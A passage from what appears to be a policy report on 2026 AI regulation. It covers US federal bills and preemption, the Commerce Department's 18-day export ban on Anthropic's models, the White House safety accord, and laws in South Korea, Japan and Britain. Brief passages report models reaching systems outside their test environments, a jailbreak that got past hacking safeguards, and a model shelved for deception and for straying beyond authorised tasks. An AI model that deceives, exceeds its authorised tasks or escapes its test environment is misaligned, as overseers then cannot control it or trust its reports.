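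The letter sets a more demanding condition than Steinhauser had in June. A strict enough federal ceiling could meet Steinhauser's condition that a standard protect as much as it preempts, but the coalition wanted a floor however strict the federal rules were. A year of proposals that offered little in return for preemption may have hardened this position, although many of these groups would probably have defended state authority anyway.

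### After the November elections

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that replaced the ceiling with a floor. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision also added a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself.

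The election changed what Trahan had to concede. While Republicans controlled the House, a Democrat who wanted to advance a frontier bill needed a Republican partner and had to accept preemption to get one. From January, her own party would decide which bills reached the floor. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

But Democrats had started proposing AI rules before the election. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described a "plethora" of Democratic proposals in early October, and a fear that Republicans would force through their own bill between the election and January. New evidence that AI was speeding up AI research also caused alarm in November. The election was probably the main reason Trahan could drop preemption, while the incidents and warnings better explain why the new bills are so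 much stricter.

Two of these bills appeared in the first days of December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them with Trahan's in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for Transformer, a publication that clearly favours stronger rules. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

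| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage | Summary published 19 November | Announced 3 December | Draft text published 2 December |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
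| Release of a model | Government can block it if dangerous | Needs approval first | Must meet federal standards; Commerce Secretary can block it |
| Stronger state laws | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

FRONTIER is the lightest of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR is a licensing system of the kind Anderljung and colleagues discussed in 2023 and Howard warned against. SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. Its most ambitious provision would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, or how much the company puts into developing them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

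Rep. Sara Jacobs described SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy, its Republican sponsor, said it would leave room for Utah and other states to write their own safeguards. Preemption has never united Republicans, since many of them also defend their states' powers.

Most of SAFE's duties would start 18 months after it became law, apart from an emergency power to halt models. Hashim and colleagues consider this far too slow, but the delay might give the regulator time to hire staff and write standards, which the EU failed to do before its own deadline. One advantage of a floor is that state laws would stay in force during the delay. If a ceiling with the same delay overrode state laws from the first day, developers would have neither state nor federal duties for a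 year and a half.

A federal floor does less for coordination, because companies still have to track every state that might exceed it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election. But the three state frontier laws allow federal rules to substitute for some or all of their own under certain conditions. A federal law strong enough to meet those conditions could remove much of the duplicate work without overriding state law.

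None of these bills is close to becoming law. Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 they need to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. To override a veto by Trump, they would need two-thirds of both houses, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Republicans will therefore have a say in any law passed before 2029, and some may again ask for preemption.

### Money and opinion polls

In August 2025, after the Senate rejected the moratorium, AI industry investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates). It started with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Hashim thought its aim was to discourage politicians from regulating AI.

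By October 2026, Leading the Future was struggling. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that it had raised nothing in the previous quarter, while groups that favour AI safety rules had become a major source of campaign money. Some of that money came from the AI industry: Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports safeguards. The contest was therefore partly between AI companies with different views of regulation.

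Callander feared that a growing industry would use its money to block regulation. The midterms are an encouraging counterexample, but they are a single case in which the industry was divided, and the Democratic victory could have had many causes besides AI.

A Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 91% of Americans want the country to establish safety guardrails for AI, and that 74% do not trust the leaders of AI companies. These results do not settle the argument over preemption, because people who want a single national standard also want guardrails.

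Voters' views on AI are harder to infer from the election. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres mattered a lot to them. The question combined the two issues, so some of these voters may have objected to a nearby data centre but had no opinion on audits of frontier models. Smith says AI was rarely the main issue of the campaign, whereas Senator Bernie Sanders told CNN that it had become a major issue across the country.

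### The fall in technology shares

Technology companies lost $2.5 trillion in market value in the days after the election. Smith takes this as a sign that investors were reacting to the new political landscape. If so, the loss would be a cost of regulation that did not yet exist.

The timing alone is weak evidence. Forecasters considered a Democratic victory increasingly likely in early October, so share prices should have reflected much of the risk before the election. Investors may also have worried about taxes, investigations, limits on data centres or the high price of AI shares.

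The size of the fall is another reason for doubt. Fifty copies of New York's law might cost ten developers $370 million a year. If that continues forever and investors discount it at 4%, it is worth about $9 billion today, which is less than 0.4% of the loss. Stricter rules, such as a power to block releases, could cost far more, but nobody has shown how much of the fall came from the prospect of such rules. A fall in share prices also measures investors' expected losses and leaves out any harm that a law would prevent.

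### Which side delayed a federal law

Early state bills helped produce the campaign for preemption. Without SB 1047, Colorado's Act and the many bills that followed, the campaign would have had no patchwork of state laws to object to. Leicht is probably right that the fight over SB 1047 left the bill's opponents better organised.

It is much harder to show that this backlash delayed a federal safety law. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley outlined a federal licensing system in September 2023, five months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, and Congress did not act on it. When members of Congress wrote detailed bills in 2026, they borrowed the compute threshold, the revenue test and much of the structure of the state laws. The state laws gave Congress a tested draft, as the Center for American Progress had hoped separate state laws would.

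The case against preemption without a substitute is stronger. Such preemption failed in the Senate in 2025 and again in the defence bill, and Blackburn said she abandoned it because there was no federal protection. The attempts took up most of a year that Congress could have spent negotiating the content of a law. They also gave opponents grounds to suspect that later offers were a way to remove state rules while giving little in return. House Democrats quickly rejected the June draft, even though it was stricter than the state laws in some respects, which fits that explanation.

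Preemption accounts for only part of the delay. The administration showed little interest in binding frontier rules before April 2026, so a bill without preemption would probably have failed in 2025 too. The Senate talks in September stalled over who would test the models, and the House had not voted on any of its 11 AI bills. Dropping preemption has produced stronger proposals, but they have so far attracted only one Republican sponsor.

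## United States executive action on frontier models in 2026

Congress passed no law on frontier AI in 2026, but the Trump administration intervened in the release of particular models. In June, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline for 18 days. The administration also set up voluntary testing before release, and in September it persuaded six companies to promise outside audits.

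### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access first so they could fix their own systems. No law required this, and another developer might have chosen differently. Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes the White House's response as an attempt to prepare before hackers had similar tools.

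The White House drafted an executive order and planned a signing with technology executives on 21 May, but Trump called it off, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, PBS News reports. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. One of the few changes shortened the time the government could examine a model before its developer shared it with anyone else. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

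*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, sets out a voluntary process. Agencies design a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government early access, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who get access next. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence or any other compulsory approval for new models.

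Unlike the state laws, the order defines a frontier model by what it can do, so the NSA can update the definition without waiting for a legislature. But the test is secret, so a company cannot determine on its own whether its model is covered. The review is also limited to hacking, although a model might be dangerous in other ways.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order provided no new funding and that the review would miss any major developer that declined to take part. Agencies had until 1 August to design the process. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished it that month but did not publish it.

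The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to test their major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements left out other frontier companies and did not provide for publishing the test results.

### The directive of 12 June

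Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. It also launched Mythos 5, a related model for a narrower group of users. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter required it to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later represented a customer suing the government.

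The ban covered foreign companies, citizens of allied countries, people in the United States on temporary work visas, and Anthropic's foreign employees. The legal definition of who counts as foreign leaves out permanent residents of the United States, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, so accounts of a ban on everyone without US citizenship are slightly too broad. Because Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed online.

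In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. According to the company, the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and it exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

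The government's supporters described something much more serious. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and resorted to export controls only when the company refused. Outsiders had no good way to decide between these accounts because the letter contained no technical findings.

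Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation did that kind of assessment. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but S&P Global (2026) reports that they did no such review before this letter, and that Kessler said none was required.

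The government lifted the ban in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approval covered American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, and users began to regain access on 1 July.

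### Whether using a model is an export

American export law covers technical information as well as goods. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law can treat the disclosure as an export to that person's home country. Sending a foreigner the weights of a controlled model would fit this rule fairly well. But someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

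The Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and the industry relied on this advice, according to Mayer Brown. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela, yet it cut off users in Canada.

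The department has two better arguments. First, a foreign laboratory could ask Fable a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access might eventually give away much of the technology. The Harvard Law Review replies that export rules on releasing source code to foreigners do not cover the finished program, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the code from it. Second, Rozenshtein suggests that some answers, such as working attack code, could themselves be controlled technology. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

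No court ruled on the government's legal theory. Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Legion LegalTech, a company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and said that every day without Fable was eroding its ability to survive. The company dropped the case once access returned. An order that lasts 18 days will usually end before a judge can rule on it, so the government can use the theory again.

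### How voluntary the review is

United States law still does not require a developer to get approval before releasing a model, but officials have sometimes spoken as if it did. Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

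OpenAI limited its next release, GPT-5.6, without any public order. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government asked the company to offer the model only to vetted partners at first. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider release within weeks.

A developer deciding whether to share a model early has to weigh the delay from government review against the risk of a ban. Suppose review would delay a launch by five days and skipping it might lead to an 18-day ban like the one on Fable. Counting only lost days, the developer should share the model if it thinks the chance of a ban is above 5/18, or about 28%. If review added the full 30 days, the developer would lose fewer days by skipping it even if a ban were certain. But most developers already test their models for weeks before launch, so the review could run at the same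 time and add little delay. A sudden ban also does more damage per day than a delayed launch, because customers may have built products on the model.

But sharing a model with the government early does not guarantee that it won't be banned. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, yet it still received the letter. A company whose model is exceptionally good at hacking would therefore be unwise to release it against officials' wishes, whatever the 2 June order says about licences. There is much less evidence that this applies to models without such abilities.

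### The accord and the SI Force

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached computer systems outside their test environments. Public concern was also growing, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

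On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the whole system. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

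Trump then created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

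In early December the White House published dates for the promises made by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
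| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and schedule for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

The promises remain voluntary, and the accord sets no date for the audits themselves. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who starts work much later. The Illinois audit requirement begins in January 2028, a year after the accord's deadline, but a large developer that ignores it can be fined. The accord's main advantage is that it covers the six companies immediately.

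It is uncertain whether the government can judge AI developers' work independently. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the centre's assessments determine which models the Commerce Department blocks, political pressure on its staff could affect which company loses access to its market.

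### What companies did themselves

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

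Both companies also gave outside organisations internal access. In October Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

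These assessors might count as the outside evaluators that the accord asks for. They may learn more than the Illinois auditor, who checks only compliance. But a company that invites assessors can later narrow or end their access, and the accord's other four signatories may choose less demanding assessors.

Shelving a model is expensive, and no regulator ordered OpenAI to do it. OpenAI would probably have shown some of this restraint under any government, since a deceptive model is a poor product. But it made the decision three months after the Fable ban, and its executives knew that the government could act against a model it considered dangerous. It is hard to tell how much the decision reflected the company's own standards and how much it reflected that threat.

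### Executive action and rule by statute

The best argument for executive action is speed. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable's launch, while the EU took more than three years to turn its first proposal into a law in force. Executive action can also be easier to undo. Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days, while Colorado needed two years to replace an AI law that nobody had enforced. According to the theory of waiting, acting before all the evidence is available is more reasonable when a rule is easy to repeal.

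Statutes can also work quickly if they include emergency powers. Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR to block ChatGPT within ten days of a data leak. It also gave OpenAI a list of changes to make, from which other companies could learn something about what the law required. Anthropic's competitors learned much less from the letter of 12 June. Anthropic argued that if officials applied the same standard to every company and recalled models over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop.

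The strongest argument that the ban was arbitrary is that officials did not apply it to everyone. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the ban. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. None of this proves favouritism, and two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. But that was a request, whereas Anthropic had received an order, and without published criteria nobody can check whether the models' risks justified the difference.

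The process caused unease across political lines. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. The free-market Cato Institute asked Congress to pass a framework. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Kessler replied to the committee that more regulation would not necessarily improve national security.

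A statute would give companies clearer grounds for appeal, but not always a quick ruling. OpenAI waited about 16 months for a Rome court to annul its Italian fine. A company whose main product has been blocked needs a ruling within days, so a law that lets officials block models would need to provide a fast appeal as well as a clear standard.

People outside the United States had the least protection. They lost access because of a decision in Washington that their governments had no part in, and the first exemptions went to American organisations. As written, the ban even covered staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. A hospital in Canada may run the same vulnerable software as one in Ohio, but it would have had to wait longer for the model that could find the flaws. A national statute would not necessarily solve this, since Congress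 could also favour Americans.

### The cost of having no statute

The June ban shows that companies can bear regulatory costs even in a country without a frontier AI law, contrary to what opponents of early rules often assume. How much Anthropic lost depends on what customers would have spent on Fable and Mythos beyond what they spent on its older models. If that was $1 million a day, the 18-day ban cost Anthropic $18 million. By comparison, on the rough assumptions used earlier, New York's and Illinois's laws together might cost a large developer an extra $2.5 million a year.

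Other companies also had to prepare for a letter they might never receive. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, an essay otherwise critical of Anthropic's support for regulation, predicts that unexplained export controls will make developers delay new models. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but a delay of a few weeks would be hard for outsiders to detect.

These events show that the absence of a frontier statute can cause harm, but not that a statute would have caused less. Under a licensing law, officials might have kept Fable off the market for longer than 18 days while they examined it. Unless Congress also limited the Commerce Department's export powers, a licensed company could still receive a letter like the one Anthropic received.

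## South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom are all mid-sized AI powers, but they made different decisions about when to regulate AI. South Korea passed a binding law that took effect in January 2026. Japan passed a law in 2025 that relies on companies' cooperation and contains no fines. The UK government has been discussing a bill since 2024 but has not introduced one in Parliament.

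| | South Korea | Japan | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | AI Basic Act | AI Promotion Act | No AI statute; a planned bill |
| In force | 22 January 2026 | Fully since 1 September 2025 | No date |
| Who has duties | Companies that develop AI or offer it to users in Korea, including foreign ones | Companies that develop, sell or use AI in their business | Whoever existing laws cover |
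| Maximum fine | 30 million won (about $20,000) | None | None specific to frontier AI |
| Position in December 2026 | Fines suspended until at least January 2027 | Government relies on guidance and requests | Government wants international principles first |

### What South Korea's law requires

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. Article 1 states that the Act is meant both to protect human rights and to strengthen national competitiveness, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) argues that the Act's regulatory provisions threaten to undermine its provisions for promoting AI.

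Unlike the American state laws, the Act covers both frontier models and everyday uses of AI. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the Act's duties into three sets. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users about it in advance and label its output. Companies that develop or offer "high-impact" AI, in areas such as hiring, lending, health care and energy, must manage its risks, explain its results, protect users, keep records and provide human supervision. Developers of frontier models have separate safety duties.

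The high-impact duties resemble the EU's high-risk rules but differ on human oversight. The EU requires it for high-risk systems, while under the Korean ministry's guidelines a system usually does not count as high-impact if a person with real authority reviews its output and makes the final decision. An employer can therefore avoid most of the duties by having a manager properly check each rejection.

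The safety duties apply only to a frontier model that meets three tests. It must have been trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, represent the state of the art, and be able to affect life, safety or basic rights widely and seriously. The compute threshold is the same as in the three American state laws. The second test partly solves the problem of thresholds going out of date, because a model that has fallen well behind the frontier should no longer be covered, even if its training passed 10^26 FLOP. But it also leaves developers unable to be sure before training whether their model will be covered.

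The developer of such a model must assess its risks every quarter, using a team independent of its development and marketing staff, and send documentation of its safety measures to the government. It must report a serious incident within 24 hours, follow up within seven days and send a final report within 15 days. If the fatal factory accident in the earlier example happened in Korea, the developer would have to report it by day 1, two days before New York's deadline, even if the danger was over. Korea's rule is stricter than the others but does not contradict them.

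South Korea's maximum fine is about a fiftieth of the $1 million that Illinois can impose for a first violation. A company risks a fine if it fails to tell users about AI, fails to appoint a Korean representative when the law requires one, refuses an inspection, or ignores a corrective order (Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists the last three). A frontier developer that neglects its safety duties would therefore normally receive an order before a fine.

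### A year without fines

In December 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT rejected calls to suspend the duties, but promised flexible enforcement and a suspension of fines, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The grace period lasts at least a year. During that time the ministry will generally investigate companies only in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The ministry can still issue corrective orders, but it will seldom know when one is needed because it will rarely investigate.

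Few companies were ready when the Act took effect. Shortly before then, the Startup Alliance, a Korean organisation that supports new companies, surveyed 101 AI start-ups. Only two of them (2%) said they had a plan and were preparing, a figure that Kim Si-so (2026) repeats in *Employers' Federation: "AI Basic Act Penalty Suspension Must Be Extended"*. Even if the sample was random, the true share could be as high as 7%. The Alliance represents companies that wanted a lighter law, so it had some interest in a low number. The survey is also a poor guide to how many companies are ready now, after almost a year of guidance.

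The ministry set up a help desk, which had received 461 online questions by late September. Of these, 212 were about the transparency duties and 117 were about whether a system was high-impact, according to Cho Byeo-ri (2026), in *"Gaps in Interpretation" Across the AI Basic Act*. One complaint was about invisible watermarks. A company may use one instead of a visible label, but must then also tell users in text or speech that AI made the content, which removes much of the reason for choosing an invisible watermark.

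The ministry caused some of the confusion. Park Dong-hae (2026) reports in *Rules Even for In-House AI?* that the ministry published a draft notice on high-impact duties in March 2026 and one on frontier safety in July, but had finalized neither by late October. A Korean business federation requested both notices among 19 changes, and also asked whether a company that builds AI only for its own staff has the same duties as one that sells it. South Korea has therefore repeated the EU's mistake of starting a law before its technical details were ready, although it suspended the fines rather than postponing the duties as the EU did.

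Legislators are already trying to change the Act in different directions. Ahn Se-jun (2026) reports in *From Managing High-Risk AI to Easing Labels* that they introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would let the government designate and manage models that threaten national security, and another would exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from labelling. Park Jong-jin (2026) reports in *AI Basic Act Set to "Tidy Terms, Keep Minimum Regulation"* that a study group convened by the ministry has drafted a more cautious reform, which would tidy up the Act's terms and keep minimal rules for general-purpose AI.

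### What a grace period saves and what it loses

A grace period protects companies from punishment for misreading an unclear law. It also gives the regulator an easy way to find out which parts are unclear, because companies have a reason to ask questions when the duties already apply. About 70% of questions to the help desk concerned two subjects, so the ministry knows what to fix first. Fewer companies would have asked if it had postponed the duties.

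The grace period saves companies little in fines. Suppose complying would cost a company $50,000 and it expects a one-in-ten chance of receiving the maximum fine of $20,000. Its expected fine is $2,000, so the fine alone would not make compliance worthwhile either during the grace period or afterwards. An order to suspend a service could cost far more than $20,000, so the ministry's willingness to investigate matters more than the date on which fines begin.

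Without investigations, there are no decisions to clarify the Act's vague terms. A start-up that did not know in January whether its loan-scoring program was high-impact may still not know in December. Careful companies pay for compliance while their competitors can ignore the Act at little risk. The Act also does less for the people it should protect. A rejected loan applicant has a legal right to an explanation, but the ministry is unlikely to investigate a lender that refuses to give one. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

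On 8 December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked the government to extend the suspension of fines beyond January because the detailed criteria were still not final. An AI developer quoted in its report feared having to rebuild systems if the criteria changed. This is a good reason to delay fines for the high-impact duties, which depend on an unfinished notice, but a weaker one for the duty to tell people that a chatbot is AI, which most companies can meet without more guidance. The ministry could start fines for the simple duties in January and for each of the others some months after it issues the relevant notice. Extending the suspension for every duty would encourage companies to delay compliance.

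### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The Act creates an AI strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and requires a national plan for developing and using AI. Under Article 7, businesses must cooperate with the government's measures, but nobody can fine a company that refuses, so the duty is closer to a voluntary commitment than a binding rule. The Act sets no compute threshold and requires no safety framework.

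The Japanese government can still put pressure on companies. Article 16 requires it to analyse cases where improper use of AI has harmed people's rights, and to respond with guidance, advice and information. A minister can make a request publicly, and a company that refuses risks its reputation and its relations with the ministries that regulate or subsidise it. Other laws, such as those on copyright and personal data, do have penalties.

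Officials first raised the possibility of using the Act in October 2025, after OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 produced clips with characters resembling those in Japanese anime. The government asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright, and the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, suggested that the Act could apply if the company did not comply voluntarily. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked X to stop its Grok chatbot from making sexualised images of real people, and the responsible minister, Kimi Onoda, mentioned the possibility of legal measures if nothing improved.

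Both companies changed their products, but Japan's influence is hard to isolate. OpenAI had promised copyright holders more control before the Japanese request became public, and several governments were pressing X at the same time. Requests work best when a company cares about its image and the harm is already visible. They would be less useful for discovering a dangerous model that a developer uses only internally, because the Act gives officials no way to force the developer to reveal it.

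### Britain's postponed bill

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government said it would seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. According to press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), the planned bill would have made companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and given the AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models, more independence.

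That paper, which the institute wrote with people from industry, universities and campaign groups, advised the government not to rush. It found no agreement on which risks were most urgent or how to test for them. It recommended a narrow bill that would cover only developers with ample resources and leave details such as thresholds to expert bodies. It also recommended keeping the Safety Institute out of enforcement, so that companies would keep trusting it, and setting a clear timeline for any later law.

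The government went further than the paper's advice against rushing. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill by at least a year to prepare a broader one. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come first. He hopes to agree them through a proposed "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

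Reaching an international agreement before passing a British statute makes some sense. American companies build most of the frontier models that people in Britain use, and a statute that matched the agreement would spare those companies another set of definitions. But negotiations between governments could take years, and Britain does not need foreign consent to require incident reports from companies that serve British users. New York and California wrote such rules without waiting for Congress.

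Britain has prepared for regulation better than most countries that delay it, because it built a respected testing institute first, which is close to what Winter and Bullock recommend. But the institute still depends on companies for access to their models, and after more than two years of postponement, companies have reason to doubt that a law will follow.

Existing British laws apply to some AI harms. In January 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X over Grok's images under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Ofcom can use the Act to punish a platform for what its users see, but the Act was not designed to check how developers test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

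### What three countries can and cannot prove

The available figures are weak evidence of how AI laws affect investment. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that Britain attracted more than three times as much private AI investment as South Korea in 2024, before either Asian law applied, so a similar gap in 2026 would not be evidence that delaying a law attracts money. Shim Jae-min (2026) reports in *AWS: Korea's AI Basic Act a "Reference Case" for Global Regulation* that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has praised South Korea's first year as a model and warned that differing national rules discourage investment. This is the opinion of a company that sells AI services in many countries, and it is not supported by any measurement.

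*Anthropic Unveils Top-Tier "Fable and Mythos 5.1"* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 worldwide, including in South Korea, but limited the more sensitive Mythos 5.1 to vetted American institutions. South Korea therefore got Fable despite having a binding law, while Britain, which has no such law, still did not get Mythos. But fines under the Korean law are suspended, so we cannot infer from the launch how companies would react if the law were enforced.

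Spending on regulators differs more clearly. Park Jong-jin (2026) reports in *AI Safety Budget: A 224-Fold Gap With Performance and Infrastructure* that South Korea's science ministry plans to spend over 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027, and less than 30 billion won, about $20 million, on safety and trust. The Tony Blair Institute's paper put Britain's funding for its Safety Institute at £400 million until the end of the decade, or roughly £70 million a year, compared with £10 million in total to help existing regulators build AI skills. The two budgets cover different work, but Britain, which has no power to regulate frontier models, appears to spend several times as much as South Korea on examining them.

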